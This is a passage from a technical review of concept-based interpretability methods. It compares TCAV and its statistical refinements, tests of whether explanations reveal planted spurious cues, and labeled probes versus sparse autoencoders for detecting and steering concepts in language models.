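Borderline pictures may not be the whole explanation. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b to their measurements, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited random pictures. For stripes, zigzags and dots in one layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curves imply the following:

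| Way of computing the CAV | Share of CAV variance at N = 300 that would remain | Standard deviation of the TCAV score that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 31% | 0.018 |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 0.037 |
| SVM | 98% | 0.055 |

The scores were least stable where the CAVs had nearly stopped improving, so some of the remaining variation probably comes from fitting the classifier. The variation in this table is small, but in one layer of a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the remaining standard deviation was about 0.15, which is large enough to change a conclusion.

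Wenkmann and Garreau recommend stabilizing a score by averaging it over several CAVs, since averaging over s CAVs divides the variance by s. When repairing a network, a stable direction matters more, and for that they recommend computing a single difference of means from all the pictures. They treat the concept examples as fixed, so neither recommendation accounts for chance in which examples were chosen, and Concept X would get a very stable score.

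### Replacing the hard threshold

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) removes the jump at zero. It counts a picture with sensitivity S as Φ(αS), instead of as 1 or 0 depending on the sign of S. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets how steep the curve is. A very large α gives ordinary TCAV, and an α near zero gives every picture a value near 0.5.

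For a whole class, they first divide each picture's sensitivity Sᵢ by its standard deviation τᵢ, which measures how much Sᵢ would vary if someone drew new example pictures:

score = average of Φ(κSᵢ/τᵢ)

When κ is 1, each picture's value is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior expectation either way. The five zebra pictures from the original TCAV example had sensitivities of 1.0, 0.04, −0.14, 0.24 and 0.56. If τ is 0.2 for all of them, their values are 1.00, 0.58, 0.24, 0.88 and 1.00, and the score is 0.74. Turning the CAV by 11 degrees, which lowered the ordinary score from 0.8 to 0.6, lowers the α-TCAV score only to 0.71.

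The other recommended setting is κ = 1/√(s − 1), which gives the same expected score as averaging over s separate CAVs, with no greater variance. When the true sensitivity is zero, the variance is about a third lower. Schnoor and colleagues therefore dispute dividing the pictures among several CAVs, because smaller batches make each CAV noisier and pull the average score toward 0.5. For example, if a picture's sensitivity lies two standard deviations above zero when one CAV uses all the examples, an ordinary CAV gives the correct sign about 98% of the time. Dividing the examples into 16 batches makes the noise four times as large, so each batch's CAV gives the correct sign only 69% of the time. The picture's average score is then about 0.69, although its sensitivity is clearly positive.

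Wenkmann and Garreau's advice still holds for someone using the ordinary score, since averaging makes that score more stable. The smooth score is equally stable with one CAV, but the user has to estimate τ.

α-TCAV also handles concept X better, because τ includes the variation due to the concept examples. With unlimited negatives and u = 1, ordinary TCAV gives concept X a score of 1.0 in the layer where all gradients are the same. With κ = 1, α-TCAV gives 0.84, which leaves a 16% chance that the true effect is negative.

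Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on ten attributes and ten species of birds, with 250 newly drawn CAVs for each setting. The version designed to match averaging had the lowest variance, and its scores were close to the averaged scores. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mostly affects how confident we can be in the scores.

The same experiment showed that smoothing cannot remove the influence of species on a CAV. It used two reference directions, one computed from all birds with and without an attribute, and the other computed by comparing birds within each species and averaging the differences. The two references often gave different counts of pictures with a positive sensitivity, because attributes are more common in some species than in others. For some smoothed scores, the error relative to the within-species reference rose slightly as the number of examples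 grew. More examples reduced the noise, but the CAV still pointed partly toward the species instead of the attribute.

### Searching many candidates

A test that is valid for one concept is not enough when someone tests many and reports the best. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) compares the search for concepts to screening thousands of genes for a link to a disease. If 1,000 candidate directions are all meaningless, about 50 will still pass at the 5% level by chance.

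This favors users who choose one concept in advance, but only if they test just that one. Testing ten concepts at five layers makes 50 tests, and Kim and colleagues' correction covers only two. Permutation tests also need more shuffles as the number of tests grows. With 500 shuffles, the smallest nonzero p-value is 0.002, which is above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.001 for 50 tests.

Automated discovery makes many comparisons. ACE starts with 25 clusters per class. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level. Ranking the concepts also tends to put one with a lucky score at the top. If 25 meaningless concepts had scores scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would average about 0.70. ACE's clusters come from pictures of the class, so many of them probably do matter, and the real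 error rate should be lower. But the top score will still tend to be too high, and a user could check it by computing it again with segments from new pictures.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, which can be too strict for a broad search. Many researchers instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. Janik and Sankaran describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts J p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with jα/J, where α is the acceptable rate. It accepts all candidates up to the last one that falls below its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.60 and a rate of 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first.

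TCAV scores don't fit this procedure well. A direction can have positive sensitivity for every picture in a class, which gives it a score of 1.0. Janik and Sankaran say its p-value must then be zero, but by their own formula it would be the share of random directions that also score 1.0, which could be large in a late layer. Either way, the score can't distinguish a strong effect from a weak one once all the signs agree. They therefore looked for directions whose sensitivities had an unusually large standard deviation compared with the rest. In a toy network with 20 hidden units, this picked out directions that matched the boundaries between the classes. The approach assumes that most candidates are meaningless, which is reasonable for random directions but less so for ACE's clusters.

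Overlapping concepts are a further difficulty because their test results are not independent. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) addresses this for explanations that predict the class from a weighted sum of concepts. In these explanations, noise and correlations can give an unimportant concept a large weight. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the concept variables that keep their correlations but carry no extra information about the class, so a real concept has to do better than its copy to count as important. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no effect, so a value of 20 or more is strong evidence of one. It ranks the concepts by importance and controls the false discovery rate no matter how the e-values depend on one another.

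## Whether either approach finds a cue nobody thought to test

A significance test can only assess a concept that somebody has proposed. The strongest objection to user-defined concepts is that a network may rely on something its users never consider. The main worry is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), including Been Kim, describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. They tested whether TCAV and other explanations would alert such an engineer.

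### Networks with a known flaw

The researchers planted three cues: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They added one cue at a time to the training pictures of a single class, such as "pre-puberty" in a set of hand X-rays sorted into five age groups. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

A network doesn't always learn a planted cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) describes classifiers that came to rely on laughter in recordings of applause, and on three other planted background sounds, but showed no sign of relying on a clock in recordings of dogs. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured reliance directly:

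spurious score = (pictures that switch to the class after someone adds the cue) / (pictures without the cue that the network had assigned to other classes)

If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 such X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The study counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. It therefore leaves out networks that rely only partly on a cue, which are probably harder to detect.

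Three measures compare the explanations of sound and flawed networks. The known-cue measure checks whether the explanation identifies the cue when the user has examples of it. The unknown-cue measure compares the two networks' explanations when the user has no such examples. If these explanations look alike, the user can't tell from them that a network is flawed. The false alarm measure checks whether the explanation wrongly attributes a sound network's predictions to the cue.

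For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, when the researchers tested the cue itself. When they tested only the ordinary concepts, TCAV scores did not differ significantly between sound and flawed networks for any of the three cues.

TCAV correctly showed that the sound networks did not rely on the cues, while saliency maps produced more false alarms. On tagged hand X-rays, the sound networks' saliency maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map highlighting only the tag, where 1 means identical.

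Finding no difference for unknown cues doesn't prove that there is none. There were only six ordinary concepts for the hand. If each test compared six scores with six others, the two sets could barely overlap and still count as different. But the way TCAV works is also a reason to expect similar scores.

### Why the other scores look normal

Suppose a layer has two activations, one for the wrist and one for the tag. A sound network computes its pre-puberty score as 2 × wrist, and a flawed one as 2 × wrist + 5 × tag. The CAV for the wrist is (1, 0), so both networks have a sensitivity of 2 and a TCAV score of 1.0. Only the CAV for the tag, (0, 1), distinguishes them, with a sensitivity of 0 in the sound network and 5 in the flawed one.

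TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so the wrist would still score 1.0 if the flawed network barely used it, computing 0.1 × wrist + 5 × tag. TCAV also tests each concept separately, and the scores don't add up to a total, so the engineer can't tell from them that a concept is missing. She has no copy of the network without the flaw for comparison, so she might not recognize an unusual score. ELUDE's leftover directions might show that the listed concepts don't account for all the network's answers.

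### What a warning changed

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
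|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned TCAV users rejected the flawed network, and the researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning. Unwarned TCAV users rated the network one point lower than people who saw no explanation did, a statistically significant difference. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so they may have hesitated without finding the cue.

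Whether people recommend a network is also an indirect measure of whether they found its flaw. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people judged a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

TCAV can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but does not suggest one, so the objection to user-defined concepts is correct. How much this matters depends on how often a cue is unforeseeable. Adebayo and colleagues mention an earlier hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, and a careful auditor could keep a checklist of such cases. With tags and stripes on the list, the auditor would have caught two of the three planted cues. The list would not have helped with the blur, which TCAV missed even when the researchers tested for it, or with a cue that nobody had encountered before.

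### Whether discovery recovers a planted cue

ACE found that jerseys mattered most for basketball, which shows that automated discovery can find a concept few people would list. But one example isn't enough to estimate how often discovery succeeds, and measuring that rate requires cues that researchers know about in advance.

Adebayo and colleagues tested ACE's first step, segmentation. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and was ineffective for stripes and blur. At the same rate, about 12 of the 50 pictures that ACE normally uses would have a separate segment for the tag, so ACE's rule against rare clusters would probably discard the tag's cluster.

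Delzer and Bender tested a related method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). For each picture, SpRAy estimates how much each activation contributed to the network's answer, then groups pictures with similar patterns. If a network recognizes some smiles by the mouth and others by a watermark, the two kinds of picture should form separate groups. The researchers used SpRAy to label which pictures contained a known cue, in nine versions of their datasets:

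| Cue | Versions with complete labels | Lowest label accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 2 of 2 | 82% |
| Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20% |
| Tint of tissue pictures | 1 of 2 | 65% |
| Size of ovarian follicles | 1 of 1 | 63% |
| Gender, in recognizing blond hair | 0 of 2 | – |

In the worst case, SpRAy put 30 portraits in the group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there. The test was hard because most versions had 1,000 pictures, with only 10 in each of the rare groups that broke the link between cue and class. The researchers knew which cue to look for, but they still had to try many settings and draw most of the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have repeated their results.

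SpRAy also grouped pictures by features that nobody had thought to test. One was a black bar across some tissue pictures, all from the healthy class. Another was the background color in the portraits. However, the researchers did not check whether the networks relied on either feature.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) set a clearer standard for success before the experiment. Its automated search had to confirm the true cue in at least four of five datasets, and at least half of the cues it confirmed had to be correct. The search missed this target under the strict rule for confirming a cue, but met it in one run under a more lenient rule.

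Two of the difficulties would affect other methods too. On portraits, a language model's summaries of picture captions never included gender as a cue, because the model was instructed to leave out the object's identity. In another dataset, the pictures available for the search were so similar to the training data that the classifier made at most five errors per class, which left almost nothing to investigate.

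### Looking for cues in the training data

*ConceptScope* avoids the second difficulty by examining the training pictures instead of the classifier's mistakes. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. It keeps the 3,103 of the autoencoder's 32,768 directions that seem interpretable, and GPT-4o names each direction from the five pictures that activate it most.

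The next step separates concepts that define a class from those that merely accompany it. Let P be CLIP's similarity between a picture and the name of the class. For each concept, the method calculates two averages over the class's pictures:

necessity = average of P(whole picture) / P(picture without the concept)

sufficiency = average of P(concept alone) / P(whole picture)

The alignment score is the mean of the two. When the researchers pasted cut-out albatrosses onto ocean backgrounds, the seabird concept scored 1.05 and the ocean concept 0.83, so the ocean counts as context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater, so a classifier could learn to rely on sand.

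The researchers tested recovery on datasets in which each class had a known cue. They retrieved the 10 test pictures that most strongly activated a discovered bias concept and counted how many contained the correct cue. The share was 100% on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and on the CelebA portraits. On three versions of NICO++, a harder collection, it was 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. The new method also found cues that nobody had annotated, such as necklaces on mannequins and New York City in pictures of ice rinks.

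These are the best recovery rates for a method based on discovered concepts, but they measure only part of an auditor's task. Retrieving the right pictures doesn't show that a person would notice the cue in them. *ConceptScope* reports an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class, which would mean about 2,450 candidates for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The method also relies on CLIP to determine what is spurious. That is reasonable for albatrosses, but CLIP is probably unreliable at identifying which parts of an X-ray matter for bone age.

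A classifier also may not use a cue that is present in its training data. In 34 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy was lower on images where the bias concept was weak, even if the concepts that define the class were strong. This is consistent with the classifiers relying on the cue, but images with unusual surroundings may be harder to classify for other reasons.

### Whether people notice the cue

Sixt and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether discovered concepts help people find a bias. They generated pictures of two imaginary block animals that differed in leg position. Color helped tell the animals apart when the legs were ambiguous, and block shape was also correlated with the class. They changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the network relied mainly on the legs, then on color, and weakly on shape. Background and posture had no consistent effect.

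Participants saw one of three displays and judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network. One display showed pictures sorted by the network's output. Another showed counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the output. The last showed five concepts from a matrix factorization adapted from ICE. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 192 people in the analysis:

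| Display | All attributes | Legs | Color | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the discovered concepts seem to have misled people. Many participants expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and consistently, but it often covered the whole animal. The task was also easier than a real search, because the researchers named the five attributes in advance.

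This is strong evidence against that particular display but weaker evidence against discovery in general, because the concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34) and the network's negative activations ruled out the non-negative factorization that ICE normally uses. The study didn't include TCAV, so it doesn't show which approach is better. It does show that any method should have to outperform a page of sorted pictures, which requires no concepts.

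*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023), a smaller study, reported a more encouraging result. In it, 24 people compared groups of pictures from two classifiers of cats and dogs, one biased and one less biased. In 77% of answers, they judged the less biased classifier's groups to be better separated. But they had two classifiers to compare, which an auditor rarely does, and they could choose the better one without naming the bias.

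### Why diffuse cues are the hard case

A segment or a heatmap can in principle isolate a tag, because a tag has its own location. Blur overlaps with everything else in the background, so if a method highlights a blurred lawn, a person will probably name the concept "grass". Color caused a similar problem in the block animals, because a highlighted animal could mean that its color, shape or posture mattered.

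Sparse autoencoders don't need segments, so one of their directions could represent blur wherever it occurs. *ConceptScope* has directions for colors and textures, but its recovery tests did not include blur. Even if a direction did represent blur, GPT-4o or a person would still have to identify what the blurred pictures had in common to name it.

Showing the same picture with and without a change may work better. In the study of block animals, these counterfactuals raised the share of people who correctly identified the color cue from 59% to 82%. They also led more people to blame the background, because it also changed slightly in the altered pictures.

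### What would settle the question

A fair comparison would give people a mix of sound networks and networks that rely on planted cues, without telling them which is which. The researchers would first confirm each network's reliance with a measure like the spurious score. The cues should include a tag, a diffuse cue such as blur, and a cue missing from checklists that independent experts wrote beforehand.

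Some participants would use TCAV with concepts of their own choice, some would use discovered concepts, and some would see only sorted pictures. Everyone would have the same time and could label the same number of pictures. They would then describe in their own words what the network relied on and say whether it was spurious. The researchers would count the cues participants found and their false alarms on sound networks.

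The objection to user-defined concepts would matter in practice if people using discovery found more of the unlisted cues than TCAV users did, without more false alarms. It would matter much less if TCAV users found just as many. If sorted pictures worked as well as either method, auditors would have little reason to use concepts for this purpose. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one method with sorted pictures would cost about £1,400, so money should not be the main obstacle, at least for studies with ordinary volunteers.

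## Labeled directions and discovered features in language models

Since 2025, researchers studying language models have tested labeled directions and discovered features on the same tasks with the same scoring, which vision researchers seldom did. The labeled directions have mostly scored higher. However, in almost all of these tasks the researchers name the concept in advance, and Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE for people who can't name the concept beforehand.

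### The same two approaches, applied to text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each layer produces a list of activations for each token, much as a vision transformer does for each image patch, so most of the vision methods carry over directly. A CAV corresponds to a linear probe or a difference of means, learned from texts that show a concept and texts that don't. Sparse autoencoders take the place of ACE, ICE and CRAFT. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. In the other direction, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) adapted sparse autoencoders from language-model research to find concepts in CLIP.

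In text, a concept can appear anywhere in a passage, so researchers have to choose which token to read or combine the scores of all the tokens, for example by taking the highest. The dictionaries for language models are much larger than those of ICE or CRAFT, often with 16,000 to a million directions for a single layer.

The main addition is steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the activations to change what the model writes:

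h′ = h + αw

Here h is a token's activations, w is the direction and α is the strength. TCAV's derivative describes the effect of a tiny step along such a direction, whereas steering takes a large step and produces text that anyone can read.

### AxBench: detecting and steering known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of the features in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders. This should have given the autoencoders an advantage, since every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

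The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the concept examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The negative examples were the tested model's answers to other instructions. Each concept had 144 training examples at under $0.00006 each, so its labels cost less than a cent. This largely answers the old objection that labels are expensive, although someone still has to know which concept to ask for.

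For detection, the methods had to tell passages with the concept from passages without it, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated each output 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the rest scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½), or 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. These were the averages:

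| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it. Prompting detects a concept by asking a language model whether it is present, and steers by telling the tested model to include it.

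The autoencoders did badly at detection mainly because of the feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the gap between the autoencoders and the difference of means shrank by about 90%. The dictionary usually contained a good detector for the concept, but the published description that matched the concept belonged to a different feature. In a later study, for example, a feature that recognized places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

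The detection scores are weak evidence of what the models represent, because a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this classifier exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text.

The steering scores are more informative. The linear probe was as good as the difference of means at detecting concepts but less than half as good at steering toward them. This gap between recognizing a concept and changing it is what one would expect from Pahde and colleagues' results in vision models. The autoencoders' disadvantage in steering was smaller, with the difference of means beating them on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. All of these directions steered far less well than a prompt asking the model to mention the concept.

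### Whether better-chosen features can steer

Later studies suggest that AxBench understated how well autoencoders can steer, mostly because it used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish features that become active when a concept appears in the input from features that make the model write about it. This is the familiar difference between reading a concept from a network and showing that the network uses it. Features that affected the output steered much better than those that only tracked the input, which were fairly ineffective even when they seemed relevant. This would explain why choosing the features that best detected a concept did not improve steering in AxBench.

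Jørgensen and Hansen describe their work as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for features of Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. AxBench had tested LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of added weights. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

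This shows that some discovered features steer well, but it doesn't reverse the result of the comparison. The researchers kept only the best matches, so they tested concepts that the dictionary already represented well. A user who has a particular concept in mind can't choose it based on how well the dictionary represents it. These concepts were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The comparison figures for LoRA and the difference of means came from AxBench's original concepts. And because labeled posts determined which features to use and what to call them, the result supports combining labels with discovery more than it supports discovery alone.

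LoRA's original score may also be a modest target. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, compared with the roughly 0.64 that Wu and colleagues reported. The newer test used shorter outputs and different instructions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference shows how much a steering score depends on the setup.

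Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. A difference of means scored 84.5 when computed on the activations and 42.3 when computed on an autoencoder's features. The selected settings used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

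*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered a model toward the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning tasks that runs from remembering to creating. Optimizing sparse features gave the best score on five of the levels. For "understand", it scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for contrastive activation addition, a difference-of-means method. But the same kind of optimization without sparse features scored 0.907, so most of that gain came from the optimization.

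### Scarce labels, bad labels and shifted data

In AxBench, an autoencoder could use only one feature per concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) allowed more than one in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and looked for conditions that should suit autoencoders. If a few features capture a concept cleanly, a probe using those features might need fewer examples and be harder to mislead than one that can use every activation.

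They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average value differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trained with the same labels on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

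The researchers then imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They compared this person's test scores with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. The researchers repeated the test with as few as 2 training examples, and with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data. Autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and the autoencoder probe showed no advantage.

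Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make autoencoders look useful. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used every token and the ordinary probes still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers added an ordinary probe that also used every token.

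In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a task with an obvious practical use. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. They then tested the probes on prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes hadn't been trained on. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

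An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this shifted data. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar new prompts, but it did worse than the linear probe on the shifted data. The team had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

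The linear probe already scored 0.999, so this task could only show whether the autoencoders could match it. The team nevertheless took the result, together with the other negative findings, as a reason to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. They still expected the method to help investigate mysterious failures.

### Why a known concept favors labels

In all these tests, the researchers choose the concept and fit the labeled method to it. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, usually before anyone knows what the test will be.

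Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for weapons and another for fraud, and a test counts both topics as harmful. The two features' activations are (1, 0) on a prompt about weapons, (0, 1) on one about fraud, and (0, 0) on a harmless one. The weapons feature ranks the weapons prompt above the harmless one but scores the fraud and harmless prompts equally. Counting a tie as half, its AUC is 0.75. A probe trained on labeled prompts can learn the weights (1, 1) and reach 1.0. The weapons feature scores lower because the autoencoder divides harmful content more finely than the test does, which isn't a mistake in its features.

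A probe that combines several features would solve this example, so the results of studies that allowed combinations need another explanation. One cause is that autoencoders lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the AUC on shifted data dropped by 0.04 to 0.05.

Features can also be narrower than they appear. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. After they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase.

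A method fitted to labels also learns their errors. CoLA is an established collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the votes disagreed with 25% of the labels. Measured against the votes, a single discovered feature and a logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the disputed sentences, presumably because it had not been trained on their labels. This result comes from one dataset, and autoencoders had no such advantage with the random label errors in the larger experiment.

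### Separating labels from concept data

A method can be fitted to a concept without using labels for it in the usual sense. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, show how much this matters. They studied six concepts with many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method had to locate the region of activation space that represents, say, animals. The researchers picked points from that region, moved the model's activations toward them, and checked whether the model then wrote about animals and whether it mentioned many different ones. The score is the harmonic mean of AxBench's three ratings and a diversity score. For Gemma-3-1B, some of the averages were:

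| Method | Fitted to | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means between values | Concept examples, labeled by value | 1.59 |
| Factor analysis | Concept examples, unlabeled | 1.58 |
| Random points around the examples' average | Concept examples, unlabeled | 1.39 |
| One difference of means | Examples with and without the concept | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder | General text, with labels only to pick features | 0.99 |
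| Prompting | – | 0.98 |

Factor analysis, a relative of PCA, was applied to sentences about animals without labels for which animal each one was about. It did almost exactly as well as the method that had these labels. Examples of the concept helped, but labels for its individual values added very little.

The autoencoder's low score is also weaker evidence against its directions than it seems, because the best methods started from the average activation of the concept examples and moved around it, while the autoencoder's points were spread around zero. Even random points around the average scored much higher than the autoencoder on this model, though they did much worse on the larger ones. A single difference of means is a fairer comparison because it didn't start from the average either. On days of the week, its score was within 0.02 of the autoencoder's in three of the four models.

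Prompting did poorly on this very small model but beat the other methods on most of the larger ones. The largest model in these four comparisons had 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the methods would compare on the far larger models that companies deploy.

### Discovering concepts nobody listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that autoencoders may be worse at acting on known concepts, but argue that the negative results are limited to such tasks. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept. In other tasks, the researcher has to find it, for example when studying what makes people click on a headline. Even an ordinary concept like surprise counts as unknown if the researcher didn't know in advance that it was the answer.

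Their best evidence comes from a method for generating hypotheses from text. Rajiv Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper, led the team that developed it. The method trains an autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. It then selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks, and has a language model describe each one. Each description gives a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention X get more clicks". Movva's team compared the method with topic models, counts of short phrases, asking a language model directly, and a version without the autoencoder. The full method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

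Peng and colleagues also explain why imperfect features do less harm when they are used to generate hypotheses. Once a feature has suggested a hypothesis, researchers can test it without the autoencoder by labeling the texts for that concept directly. A feature that responds to only half the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it can still suggest that protests matter.

This is good evidence that autoencoders can find patterns in text, but a feature that predicts clicks shows what readers respond to, not what a language model uses. As evidence about the model itself, Peng and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues, who examined how a model completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active before the model had begun the second line. The model seemed to have planned its rhyme, and changing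 these features supported that conclusion. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text. However, this is a single case chosen for its clear result, so it doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

Autoencoders have also exposed spurious cues. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one responded to question marks. In their data, only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before training their probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's score of 0.999. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

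Labeled directions can sometimes reveal unsuspected cues too, if someone checks what activates them. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two fairly well by responding to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a period. They then ran their ordinary probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was also most active on punctuation. Discovery is therefore less exclusive to autoencoders than Peng and colleagues suggest, though an autoencoder can separately list several cues that a single probe would mix into one direction.

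Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known, and consider an autoencoder more worthwhile when its large set of features can help answer many questions or lead to discoveries.

### What vision research had already shown

Vision researchers distinguished between known and unknown concepts years before Peng and colleagues did. This distinction motivated ACE in 2019, and in 2022 TCAV revealed a planted hospital tag only when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it. Someone who knew this work could have guessed that labeled directions would outperform discovered features on a benchmark that supplies the concepts.

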